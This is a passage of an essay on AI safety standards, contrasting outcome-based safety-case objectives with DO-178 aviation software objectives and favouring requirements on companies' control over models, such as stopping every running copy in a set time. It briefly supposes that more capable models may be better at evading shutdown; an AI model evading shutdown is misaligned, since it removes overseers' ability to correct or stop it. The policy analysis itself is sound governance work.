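Optimists reply that a standard does not have to keep up with every new model if it fixes the objectives and leaves developers to choose the methods. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls safety cases future-proof for this reason. Its example of an objective is that a system should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A developer could at first argue that its model meets this objective because it is not capable of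 causing such an event. For a more capable model, the developer could argue that it meets the same objective because safeguards would prevent such an event, or because the model would not use its capabilities that way.

DO-178 gives this reply some support, since most of DO-178B's objectives survived the 2011 revision even though programming languages and tools had changed a great deal since 1992. But those objectives describe work that developers can show they have done, such as writing tests for every requirement. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' example describes an outcome, and by the 3/n rule, demonstrating it from experience would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and setting an objective of this kind does not provide a method for doing so.

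Objectives about work have the opposite weakness, since they can stop making sense when the technology changes, as traceability did for neural networks. Those about the company's control over its models may last longest. For example, a requirement that the company be able to stop every running copy within a set time does not depend on how the model works, and neither does a rule that an outsider must be able to inspect the records. Developers would still have to improve their shutdown methods, because a more capable model may be better at evading them, but testers could check each new version against the same requirement.

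OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening them as capabilities grow. On 30 November 2026 the company went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, starting with how well people can monitor the model. But ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the first limit nor the evidence needed to pass it. Until someone settles both, developers would face the same uncertainty as aircraft suppliers did under DO-178A.
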